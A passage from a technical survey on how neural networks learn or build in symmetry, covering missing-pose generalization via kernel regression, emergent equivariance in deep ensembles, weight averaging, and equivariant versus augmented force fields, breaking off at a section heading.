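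The gains on photographs were smaller. On ImageNet pictures rotated outside the training range, the network was 1.34 points more accurate than a comparable network without the extra views. The relative equivariance error of the final features under quarter-turns fell from 0.983 to 0.831, still far from zero.

### One pose missing from one class

In the experiments so far, some rotations were missing from training for every class. Generalizing should be easier when a rotation is missing for only one class, because the network can learn about that rotation from the other classes. Perin and Deny tested this with handwritten digits at eight angles, spaced 45 degrees apart. They withheld the upright images of one class, such as the 5s, and trained on everything else, including upright images of the other nine digits and 5s at the other seven angles.

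A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the combinations of digit and angle in the training set, but were far less accurate on upright 5s, which were missing from it. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved when there were more angles, and with enough of them the networks classified the missing pose correctly.

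The results are averages over experiments that withheld each of the ten digits in turn. The cases of 6 and 9 are unusually hard, because a training set without upright 9s, for example, still contains upside-down 6s that look much like them. This resemblance can't explain failures on the other eight digits. *LieAugmenter* (2025), which describes a method that learns augmentations while training the classifier, also mentions 6 and 9 as a difficulty in its tests with a restricted range of rotations.

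More angles could help for either of two reasons. The network might need many examples to learn the general rule that rotation doesn't change which digit an image shows. Or more angles might help only because they bring the poses on either side closer to the missing one, from 45 degrees away with eight angles to less than 6 degrees away with 64. Perin and Deny's theory supports the second explanation.

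### An error formula from kernel regression

The theory uses kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new point from its similarity to the training points. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, measures the similarity of two points. The prediction is

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where we choose the weights αᵢ so that f gives the correct label at every training point. If K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training points and y is the list of their labels, then α = K⁻¹y.

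Under certain assumptions about the scale of the weights, an infinitely wide neural network trained by gradient descent makes the same predictions as kernel regression. The architecture determines the kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel, and training doesn't change it, so a network in this limit can't learn that two orientations of a digit should count as similar.

Suppose we withhold point i and predict its label from the others. There is a shortcut for finding the error. Let K now include the withheld point, let ŷᵢ be the prediction for it, and let y′ be the list of labels with yᵢ replaced by ŷᵢ. The function fitted without point i already passes through every value in y′. Fitting all the points to y′ therefore gives the same function, with a weight of zero on point i, so (K⁻¹y′)ᵢ = 0. The lists y and y′ differ only in entry i, by yᵢ − ŷᵢ, which means that

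(K⁻¹y)ᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Dividing by (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ gives the error:

yᵢ − ŷᵢ = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

Suppose we rotate one image from each of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, through N angles, and list the 2N images alternately, with the first image of one class followed by the first of the other, then the second of each, and so on. Perin and Deny assume that K is circulant, so each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves of different frequencies around the list. The label vector y = (+1, −1, +1, −1, …) is the wave with the highest frequency. If its eigenvalue is λ_N, then K⁻¹y = y/λ_N.

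All the diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal, because the matrix is circulant, so each is the average ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ of the inverse eigenvalues. For a withheld point with label +1, the error is therefore

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

An error of 0 means a perfect prediction. An error of 1 means the prediction is zero, halfway between the classes, and an error above 1 means the prediction has the wrong sign.

### Four points

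The smallest interesting case has two classes, A and B, each with an upright and an upside-down image. When the images are ordered so that the classes alternate, the first row of K is (1, a, b, a), where a is the similarity between images of different classes and b is the similarity between the two orientations of one image. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, and the last corresponds to the alternating wave.

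With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their inverses are 0.45, 1.25, 1.25 and 5, which average 1.99. The error is 5/1.99 = 2.51, so the prediction for a missing image of class A is 1 − 2.51 = −1.51, which is on the wrong side. The calculation for other similarities is the same:

| a (other class) | b (same image, turned) | Error | Prediction (correct label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
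| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

In the first row, the missing image is more like the images of class B than like its own turned copy, so regression predicts class B. This can easily happen with digits. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. Separating the classes, as in the second row, makes the sign of the prediction correct, but only barely. The prediction becomes good only when the two orientations of the image are also similar, as in the third row.

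The training set in this example contains both orientations of class B, with the same label. Kernel regression can't learn from this that turning an image doesn't change its class, and then apply that rule to the other class. The images of class B affect the prediction only through their similarity to the other points. A method that could transfer the rule would predict the missing label correctly in all three cases.

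More angles reduce the error because they make neighbouring poses more alike, which has the same effect as raising b. If b reaches 1, the two orientations are indistinguishable under the kernel. The eigenvalue 1 − b is then zero, its inverse is infinite, and the error falls to zero as long as a is below 1.

A network with an invariant architecture handles transformations missing from training. Perin and Deny prove this for sideways shifts and a convolutional network that ends by averaging over all positions. They also prove that it doesn't generally hold if the network ends with an ordinary fully connected layer instead, and such a network did badly on shifted digits when one position was missing from training. Equivariant early layers are therefore not enough for a network to handle missing transformations.

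### How well the theory fits real networks

Real digits don't satisfy the circulant assumption exactly, since some images are more similar to their rotated copies than others. Perin and Deny made K circulant by averaging along its diagonals. For infinitely wide networks, the error predicted by the formula then closely tracked the exact error for hundreds of pairs of digits, in both fully connected networks and convolutional networks ending in a fully connected layer. The predicted error also roughly matched the errors of ordinary trained networks of finite width.

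The fit was worse for convolutional networks that averaged over positions. These networks had low errors on rotations missing from training, although their architecture guarantees only shift symmetry. Perin and Deny suggest that small patches of a digit, such as pieces of a stroke, may look similar before and after rotation. An architecture can evidently help with a transformation it wasn't designed for, but this isn't guaranteed.

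With all ten digits and 13 images per class, the theory's predicted accuracy and a trained network's actual accuracy rose similarly with the number of angles. Neither showed a sudden improvement that would suggest the network had learned the symmetry.

The main limitation is that the analysis assumes a fixed kernel, whereas real networks change their features during training. Those changes could in principle make the features of rotated copies more similar. Perin and Deny found no sign of this on rotated digits, but they don't rule it out for other datasets, larger networks or different starting weights. Methods that train on pairs of transformed images might also succeed where ordinary classification fails, because they teach the transformation directly.

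### From large classes to small ones

Zhou and colleagues studied the milder version of the missing-pose problem, in which small classes have too few images to show much variation. They used 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters and made the class sizes range from 4,828 training images down to five. They transformed each image once at random, by rotating it, changing its background brightness, or thickening or thinning its strokes.

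For all three transformations, the trained classifiers were less invariant on smaller classes, as measured by the KL divergence between predictions before and after a new transformation. The invariance learned from thousands of rotated characters in the largest class therefore did not fully transfer to the smallest.

The same trend appeared when Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters but made more transformed copies for the large classes, so a lack of originals doesn't explain the result. Showing the network images from small classes more often helped somewhat, but this only repeats the same few rotations. Part of the remaining trend could come from the measure, because KL divergence also rises if predictions on small classes are less stable under any kind of change.

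Their remedy is to learn the transformations from the whole dataset and then apply them to the small classes. They train a generative model to turn one image into plausible variants, without giving it the class label. The input image already shows the class, so the model can focus on learning variation that all classes share, such as lighting. They then train the classifier on real images mixed with generated variants, usually adding variants only for classes below a certain size.

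This made the classifiers more evenly invariant across the character classes. The generator also improved accuracy, averaged equally over classes, on several datasets. The figures below are for a loss designed for unequal classes, combined with more frequent sampling of the small ones:

| Dataset | Without generator | With generator |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, background brightness | 54.1% | 58.9% |
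| Characters, stroke thickness | 50.4% | 56.8% |
| Traffic signs | 77.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 20.5% | 22.0% |

The generator's images are imperfect, and without the size limit they reduced accuracy on the largest classes, which already had enough real variation. The method did not help on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of more than 8,000 species, perhaps because the generator couldn't preserve the differences between so many classes. Zhou and colleagues didn't try the method on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

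Learning the transformations is most useful when designers can't write them down, as with changes of weather or background. Ordinary augmentation can work better where it is available. On CIFAR-100 with a standard loss, RandAugment, a ready-made set of augmentations, reached 45.5%, compared with 42.7% for the generator.

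## Why can an ensemble be symmetric where its members are not?

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture that start training from different random weights. Its prediction is the average of their outputs. If the networks train with augmentation over a whole group, this average can be symmetric on every input, including those unlike the training data, even though no single network is. This is the strongest theoretical argument that augmentation can produce a symmetry that holds off the training distribution.

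In the four-pixel example, the network's output was a + b + c + d + t(a + d − b − c), and training left t at its random starting value. A quarter-turn of the image flips the sign of the last term, which has the same effect as replacing t with −t. If t and −t are equally likely starting values, then for every network that gives more weight to one diagonal, there is an equally likely network that gives more weight to the other by the same amount. The average over all possible starts is therefore a + b + c + d, which is invariant on every image.

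### The general argument

Let f_w be a network with weights w. For many architectures, we can define transformed weights gw such that

f_gw(gx) = g f_w(x).

In a fully connected image classifier, for example, gw is w with the first-layer weights moved to new pixels in the same way that g moves the image. The network with weights gw then gives the same output for the turned image as the network with weights w gives for the original.

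Two such networks, with weights w and gw, have the same augmented loss because it averages equally over every orientation in the group. The gradient of the loss at gw is therefore the transformed gradient at w. If one network starts at w and another at gw, the second network's weights remain the transformed weights of the first throughout gradient descent. So if w and gw are equally likely before training, they remain equally likely during it. Independent Gaussian starting weights meet this condition, since moving them to other pixels doesn't change their distribution.

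Now let E be the average over all starts. Rewriting the equation above gives f_w(gx) = g f_(g⁻¹w)(x), and so

E f_w(gx) = g E f_(g⁻¹w)(x) = g E f_w(x).

The second step holds because g⁻¹w has the same distribution as w, so the average is equivariant. This holds for any input x, because the training data matter only through the symmetry of the loss.

This guarantees symmetry but not accuracy. In the earlier linear example, the last two weights did not change during training. If their random starting values average to zero, the ensemble gives the new input and its swapped copy the same score, but that score is zero whatever the correct answer is.

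### Infinitely wide networks

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, first proved the result for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. In this limit, the ensemble's prediction after full training is the kernel regression described in the last section:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Gerken and Kessel show that, for a fully connected network, the kernel doesn't change if both of its inputs are transformed. Therefore

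f(gx) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(gx, xᵢ) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, g⁻¹xᵢ).

With full augmentation, g⁻¹xᵢ is also a training image. In an invariant task it has the same label as xᵢ. It has the same coefficient α too, because the table of similarities doesn't change when we replace every image with its transformed copy. So the last sum has the same terms as f(x) in a different order. A similar proof covers equivariant tasks, convolutional networks and any earlier stage of training. It doesn't cover the experiments with a missing pose, because their training set lacked some of the transformed copies.

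To test the theory, Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is given a quarter-turn. The training spins were all +1 or −1. For unfamiliar inputs, they drew spins from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. On these inputs, individual networks' predictions varied between orientations by 82% of a typical energy, but those of the largest ensembles of the widest networks varied by only about 0.8%.

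They also trained convolutional networks on images of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits, the reverse of the drift experiment by Moskalev and colleagues. This table gives the average number of orientations in which a digit received the same label as in its original orientation, counting the original itself:

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, one network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
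| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
| Steerable network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Canonicalisation | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

Under quarter-turns, the steerable and canonicalised networks were exactly invariant and the ensemble was not. With 8 or 16 rotations, interpolation between pixels broke the symmetry of the steerable and canonicalised networks too, and the ensemble did about as well as the steerable network. Comparing predicted labels is a lenient test of symmetry, because a label can stay the same when the network's outputs change.

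Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that infinitely wide ordinary networks trained with full augmentation have the same average prediction as certain group-convolutional networks, which are equivariant by design, trained without it. The two averages are equal for every input and at every stage of training, so they are equally accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In experiments, the averages agreed approximately at ordinary widths.

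### Networks of ordinary width

The general argument above doesn't require infinite width. It comes from *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024), which also proves it for training with random batches and random transformations. With this randomness, two networks that start at w and gw follow matching paths only if they draw matching transformations. But matching sequences of draws are equally likely, so the distribution of weights still stays symmetric. This version covers infinite groups such as all rotations in three dimensions, because training no longer has to include every transformation of every example.

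The proof has two main conditions. The starting weights must have a symmetric distribution, and the architecture must allow gw whenever it allows w. A convolutional network with ordinary square filters meets the second condition for quarter-turns, because a turned filter still fits in the square. A network whose filters have weights at only some of their corners doesn't meet it, because a turn would move a weight to a corner where the architecture has none.

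To test both conditions, Nordenfors and Flinth trained three ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on digits with random quarter-turns. One used filters with a symmetric pattern of weights. The other two used an asymmetric pattern, and in one of these the extra corner weights started at zero, which made the starting distribution symmetric. The unfamiliar inputs were greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of orientations with the same label, out of four, and the approximate KL divergence between orientations:

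| Filters and starting weights | Digits: same label | Digits: KL | Photographs: same label | Photographs: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric filters | 3.97 | 0.004 | 3.89 | 0.03 |
| Asymmetric filters, symmetric start | 3.96 | 0.01 | 3.82 | 0.1 |
| Asymmetric filters, asymmetric start | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.66 | 0.5 |

Breaking each condition made the ensemble less symmetric, especially on the photographs. The differences in labels were small, perhaps because the filters were only slightly asymmetric. With larger filters that had more asymmetric weights, the number for photographs fell to 3.76 even with a symmetric start, compared with 3.90 for symmetric filters.

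The ensemble with an asymmetric start became more symmetric during training, which the theorem doesn't predict. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that training may make the distribution of weights more symmetric, but they haven't proved it.

### Finite ensembles

Real ensembles are finite, so the opposite asymmetries of their members don't cancel exactly. In the four-pixel example, if t has a standard deviation of 1, its average over 100 networks still has a standard deviation of 0.1. When the theorem's conditions hold, an ensemble of M networks reduces the typical deviation from symmetry by a factor of √M. The spin experiment fits this rule. Its largest ensembles had 10,000 members, and 82% divided by 100 is 0.82%.

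Gerken and Kessel give a bound on the number of networks needed. Suppose the members' outputs for an input have a standard deviation of 1, and we want their average to be within 0.1 of the infinite ensemble's prediction with 95% probability. The bound is then about 485 networks. For an error of 0.01, it is about 48,500.

The number of networks needed depends on the input. Fully trained wide networks agree on their training examples but can disagree considerably on unfamiliar inputs, where training has not removed the effect of their random initialization. A finite ensemble is therefore likely to be least symmetric on these inputs, which are also where the theorem is most useful. In the experiment with digits and photographs, ensembles of 100 were quite invariant on digits, but ensembles of 10 were much less so, especially on photographs.

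### Partial augmentation

If training uses only a subgroup, the theorem guarantees symmetry only under that subgroup. For rotations in three dimensions, Nordenfors and Flinth suggest the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself. An ensemble trained on these would be exactly equivariant to all 60, but not necessarily to other rotations.

Gerken and Kessel show that the remaining error of an infinitely wide ensemble on an invariant task is at most ε C(x), where ε is the largest distance from any member of the full group to the nearest transformation used in training. For points in a plane, ε is about 0.77 with four evenly spaced rotations and 0.20 with 16. C(x) depends on the input, so the bound may be loose for unusual inputs. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves a similar bound for equivariance, with separate distances for the actions on inputs and outputs.

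In the clothing experiment, the ensemble trained on 16 rotations, spaced only 22.5 degrees apart, kept the same label for more than 90% of randomly chosen angles. The proof doesn't apply to augmentation over a limited range, such as rotations of up to 90 degrees in Wang's experiments, because that range isn't a group and so the loss at w and gw can differ.

### Pretrained starting weights

Developers often start from a pretrained network, so all the copies they fine-tune begin with the same weights. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) point out in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* that a single starting point has a symmetric distribution only if the weights themselves are symmetric. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an ordinary pretrained network, however many copies developers fine-tune.

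One could restore the symmetry by starting each copy from gw for a random g. But f_gw(x) = g f_w(g⁻¹x), so transforming the weights has the same effect as transforming the input and undoing the transformation on the output. Before fine-tuning, averaging these copies is therefore group averaging.

### Learning a distribution of weights

Training hundreds of networks takes a lot of compute, so *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) studies a method that needs only one training run. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction is the average output over weights drawn from that distribution. Training penalises the learned distribution for departing from a prior, which is another distribution over the weights, chosen by the designer. If the prior and the starting distribution are symmetric,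 training with augmentation keeps the learned distribution symmetric under mild conditions, and the average prediction is equivariant on all inputs.

In practice, one averages over T sampled sets of weights. Dong and colleagues prove that this adds an error to the mean squared violation, and that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. They also show that the effect of an asymmetric prior on the augmented loss vanishes as the dataset grows. This second result does not guarantee symmetry, because an asymmetric network can have a low augmented loss.

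### Making one network's weights symmetric

Averaging predictions leaves the individual networks asymmetric. Another approach is to remove the asymmetry from a single network's weights, for example by combining augmentation with the weight penalty described earlier. To see why this can work, split the weights into a symmetric part X, which is their average over the group, and an asymmetric remainder Y. When Y is small, augmented training with a penalty of ½γ‖Y‖² changes it at a rate of approximately

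dY/dt = −HY − γY,

where H describes the curvature of the augmented loss around X. If γ is large enough, Y shrinks exponentially to zero. This is the core of the convergence proof by Nordenfors and Flinth mentioned earlier. Without augmentation, the equation has an additional term, because the slope of the ordinary loss can push symmetric weights towards asymmetry. The penalty can balance this push but can't remove it, so some asymmetry remains.

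The earlier function (t² − 1)² shows how strong the penalty has to be. Its curvature at the symmetric point, t = 0, is −4. With a penalty of ½γt², the slope becomes 4t³ + (γ − 4)t. If γ is 1, t settles at about 0.87 or −0.87. If γ is more than 4, t goes to zero from any start. But the original loss is 1 at zero and 0 at the asymmetric minima, so enforcing symmetry can worsen the network's fit to the task.

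The 2025 experiments by Nordenfors and Flinth measured only how far the weights were from symmetry, so they don't show what happened to accuracy or to predictions on unfamiliar images.

### Averaging weights along the training path

Stochastic weight averaging also produces a single network. Near the end of training, random batches keep moving the weights around a minimum of the loss. The method saves the weights at intervals, often after each pass through the data, and uses their average as the final weights.

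Huang and colleagues assume that the minimum is symmetric, so the asymmetric part of the weights fluctuates around zero, and averaging T well-separated snapshots reduces its variance by a factor of T. Averaging also reduces the fluctuations in the symmetric part, which lowers the loss in general. For wide, well-trained ReLU networks and a finite group, their main theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio of the improvement in symmetry to the improvement in loss after long averaging. For quarter-turns, the bound is at most 4/3.

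They measured asymmetry as the KL divergence between a network's prediction and its average over the orbit. These are some of the results for networks trained with quarter-turn augmentation, before and after weight averaging:

| Data and network | Accuracy | Agreement of labels within an orbit | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 90.1% → 94.7% | 95.4% → 98.9% | 0.083 → 0.009 |
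| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 65.9% → 74.9% | 87.9% → 96.1% | 0.161 → 0.026 |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 61.6% → 76.3% | 88.7% → 96.0% | 0.118 → 0.027 |
| ImageNet-100, graph network | 72.4% → 72.2% | 91.1% → 93.0% | 0.088 → 0.066 |

In all 12 combinations of image dataset and network, asymmetry fell by a larger factor than the loss. The ratio of the two factors ranged from 1.14 to 5.09. In all nine tests on molecules with three-dimensional rotations, agreement rose by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, while accuracy rose in some tests and fell in others. The networks kept training during the averaging, so some of the gains could come from the extra epochs.

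All these tests used held-out data from the same datasets. The benefit may be smaller on unfamiliar inputs, because weight averaging removes only fluctuations that occur during training. In the four-pixel example, t never moves, so stochastic weight averaging leaves it at its starting value, whereas an ensemble averages over many values of t and a weight penalty shrinks it. The theory excludes this case by assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. Averaging snapshots taken around an asymmetric minimum, such as t = 1 in (t² − 1)², also keeps the asymmetry.

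### Cost compared with group averaging

For a small finite group, group averaging produces a symmetric prediction with much less computation than an ensemble. For quarter-turns, it takes one trained network and four runs per input, and the symmetry is exact. An ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 training runs and 100 runs per input, and it still deviates from symmetry by about a tenth as much as a single network typically does. Nordenfors and Flinth needed about 115 GPU-hours to train their 3,000 networks, even though each was very small and trained for only ten passes through the digits.

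For large or continuous groups, one can instead average a single network over N random transformations, which reduces the typical deviation from symmetry by a factor of √N without further training. Stochastic weight averaging and the weight penalty need less computation at prediction time because they run the network only once per input, but neither gives exact symmetry after finite training.

However, disagreement among an ensemble's members also gives an estimate of uncertainty, which is one reason people use ensembles in medical imaging and drug design. Someone who already needs an ensemble can make it more symmetric just by adding augmentation to the training. If the group is small, they can also apply group averaging to each member. This removes the asymmetry that remains in a finite ensemble, without changing the prediction of the ideal infinite ensemble, which is already symmetric.

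## When is exact symmetry worth its cost?

A network with a symmetry built in doesn't have to learn it, but the layers that guarantee the symmetry are often slower and leave designers fewer choices. If the task fully has the symmetry, we can compare how well networks with and without these layers perform using the same amount of computation. If the task has the symmetry only in part, these layers also rule out some correct answers.

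### Equal budgets on a physics task

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with GATr, a network that is exactly equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Both networks are given the positions of rigid objects at two moments in a simulated collision and must predict their positions at a third. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects with about 5,500 triangular faces in total.

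They measured compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and used budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs with practically unlimited data. For a budget C, the lowest achievable losses followed these curves:

- Ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

At every compute budget tested, the equivariant network's loss was about half the ordinary network's. The fitted ratio of the ordinary network's loss to the equivariant network's falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be constant. If extended, the fitted curves meet at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, 100 million times the largest budget tested, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would ever close.

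On the ordinary network's curve, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much compute. The equivariant network's advantage in training time is smaller. GATr performs many small operations that leave much of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, and Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same FLOP count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. A tenfold difference would cancel most of the 13-fold advantage, although better software could reduce that difference.

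A second experiment fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples. With little data, the ordinary network did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation with random shifts and rotations about the vertical axis closed this gap when training repeated a small dataset thousands of times. But when there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead, so augmentation made up for a shortage of data but not of compute.

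### Does the advantage grow with scale?

Larger differences appeared in a study of force fields, which are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. In each case the loss fell in proportion to C^(−γ), but γ depended on the architecture. The last column follows from γ:

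| Network | Geometric features | γ | Increase in compute that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | Unconstrained | 0.142 | 132 times |
| MC-EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Tensors of order 2 and above | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The same pattern held when they measured training time in GPU-hours. On this evidence, the advantage of equivariant networks grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found a roughly constant advantage.

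But symmetry can't be the whole explanation. The last three networks all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents differ widely. Raising the highest tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, though eSEN is equivariant either way. So some of the benefit must come from how much geometric detail a network can represent. The unconstrained network was also a weak baseline. Its predictions got worse with more layers, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because their training was unstable.

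They also tried teaching the symmetry through the loss by adding five randomly rotated copies of each example. This left γ unchanged but multiplied the compute per example by six. By their formula, the loss would be about 29% higher for the same total compute. In a separate test with 100 passes through 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead over the augmented network still grew with compute.

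A stronger unconstrained network gives a different result. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* compares PET, the transformer discussed earlier, with eSEN on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like molecules and peptides. PET had lower energy errors on all seven parts of the test set and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, so total training compute was similar by the paper's estimate.

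A fairer test would change only the symmetry. Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) built Rapidash, an architecture with equivariant and non-equivariant versions, for this purpose in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*. On point clouds, the more constrained versions did better when their constraints matched the task.

### Why molecular models moved to augmentation

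AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, had rotation and shift symmetry built into the part that predicts three-dimensional coordinates. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, uses a transformer and data augmentation instead. In the 2025 blog post *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi attributes this change partly to hardware. GPUs are fastest at multiplying large, dense matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. Equivariant molecular networks usually pass messages between neighbouring atoms and combine tensors, which GPUs do less efficiently. A transformer can therefore complete many more training steps in the same time.

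AlphaFold 3's task also makes a learned symmetry easier to accept. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and repeatedly removes some of it until a structure remains. If rotating the noise leads to a slightly different structure, this may be harmless as long as both structures are plausible. A force field has less freedom because each arrangement of atoms has only one correct set of forces. Joshi expected equivariance to remain useful for force fields, but became less sure after a discussion with the developers of Orb, a force field without built-in equivariance.

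Even networks that learn rotation symmetry usually have other symmetries built in. The PET paper gives a rough estimate of how many transformed copies a network would need to learn each symmetry. For an atom with 30 neighbours, learning that their order doesn't matter would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10³². Learning rotations would take about 20,000, assuming a neighbourhood radius of 4 ångström and an energy that changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström. The rotation estimate counts only the possible positions of one outer atom and omits rotations about the line from the central atom to it, so the true number of orientations is larger. However, large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

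### Force fields in 2025 and 2026

In *Orb-v3* (2025), Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues add a rotation penalty, called equigrad, to the next version of Orb. They rotate the input structure by R = exp(G − Gᵀ), where G is a 3 by 3 matrix, and compute the derivative of the predicted energy E with respect to G at G = 0. At that point R leaves the atoms where they are, so the derivative measures how quickly E would change if the structure began to turn. As in Tangent Prop, the penalty is the squared size of this derivative.

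If the derivative of the predicted energy with respect to rotation is nonzero for an isolated molecule, the predicted forces exert a net torque, so the molecule would start to spin by itself. Equigrad adds no computation when the network calculates forces as derivatives of the energy, because training already needs the same backward pass. On 103 crystals, Equigrad made the predicted energy vary about five times less across random rotations.

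Orb's speed is often an argument for dropping exact symmetry, but most of it has other causes. These are the numbers of force calculations per second for a system of 1,000 atoms:

| Network | How it obtains forces | Neighbours per atom | Calculations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE (equivariant) | From the energy | All within range | 21.2 |
| Orb-v3 | From the energy | All within range | 28.1 |
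| Orb-v3 | From the energy | At most 20 | 41.2 |
| Orb-v3 | Directly | All within range | 125.0 |
| Orb-v3 | Directly | At most 20 | 216.5 |

The version of Orb most comparable to MACE was only a third faster. Predicting forces directly and limiting the number of neighbours made a much larger difference to speed, and neither has to do with rotation symmetry. The two networks also differ in size and design, so even the difference of a third isn't a clean measure of how much the symmetry slows MACE down.

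Newer algorithms have also reduced the computation that exact symmetry requires. If the highest tensor order in a network is ℓ, the usual way of combining tensor features takes on the order of ℓ⁵ operations. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe exact methods that take on the order of ℓ³, so doubling ℓ multiplies the work by 8 instead of 32. They find no evidence that the amount of computation requires giving up exact symmetry, though they accept that unconstrained networks may be easier to train. They also note that the error of random augmentation shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies.

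The two approaches are now close in average accuracy. Lysogorskiy and colleagues examined the Matbench Discovery leaderboard on 15 November 2026, which ranks force fields by how well they predict the stability, thermal conductivity and relaxed structure of crystals. The highest-scoring models included TACE and EquiformerV3, which are both exactly equivariant to rotations, but a version of PET scored within 2% of the best. The leaderboard covers only bulk inorganic crystals, so the ranking could differ for liquids or molecules.

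### Do small asymmetries spoil a simulation?

A simulation of moving atoms may call the force field millions of times, using each result to calculate the next positions. If a network's asymmetry adds the same small, spurious push at every step, the total after a million steps is a million times one push. If each push instead points in a random direction, the total is typically only 1,000 times one push, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

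This is why randomly rotating the whole system before each force calculation, then rotating the forces back, can help, and it still takes only one run of the network per step. According to the PET paper, which cites earlier studies, unconstrained force fields often work in such simulations without any correction, and random rotations prevent systematic errors from building up over long runs.

Asymmetry can matter more when a program searches for the stable structure of a crystal, a process called relaxation. At low temperatures, titanium is unstable in its body-centred cubic structure, but the symmetry of that structure makes the force on every atom zero, so relaxation with an exactly equivariant network never leaves it. With PET, small asymmetries in the predictions moved the atoms, and the crystal ended up close to a different, more stable structure. This helps someone looking for a stable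 structure but not someone studying the cubic one. Averaging the predictions over rotations only delayed the change, while removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

The PET paper also reports relaxing 256,963 crystals. At a tolerance of 0.01 ångström for detecting symmetry, 70% kept their initial symmetry, and at 0.1 ångström, 88% did. Most of the losses at the stricter tolerance therefore came from tiny distortions. When the network predicted forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, the figures were 16% and 81%. Directly predicted forces aren't guaranteed to conserve energy, and the paper says it is safer not to use them for calculating a crystal's vibrations.

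### Telling a 6 from a 9

The physics in all these examples has the symmetry, but a half-turn can change a digit's label. Suppose that every 9 is an upside-down 6, and that a dataset contains equal numbers of upright 6s and 9s. A classifier that is invariant to half-turns then gets only one digit right in each matching pair of 6 and 9, so its error rate on these digits is 50%, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of data. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the data, so the overall error rate is at least 10%.

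A classifier that outputs probabilities can at least reflect the uncertainty by assigning 50% to 6 and 50% to 9. This is the best it can do, and it gives a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every image of either digit.

Real handwriting is less ambiguous, because many people write a 9 with a straight stem and a 6 with a curved one. Let p₆(o) and p₉(o) be the probabilities that a random 6 and a random 9 belong to orbit o. If the two digits are equally common, the minimum error rate on them is

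½ Σₒ min(p₆(o), p₉(o)).

This is 50% if the two distributions are the same, 20% if they overlap by 40%, and zero if no 9 looks like an upside-down 6.

### When a slightly wrong constraint still helps

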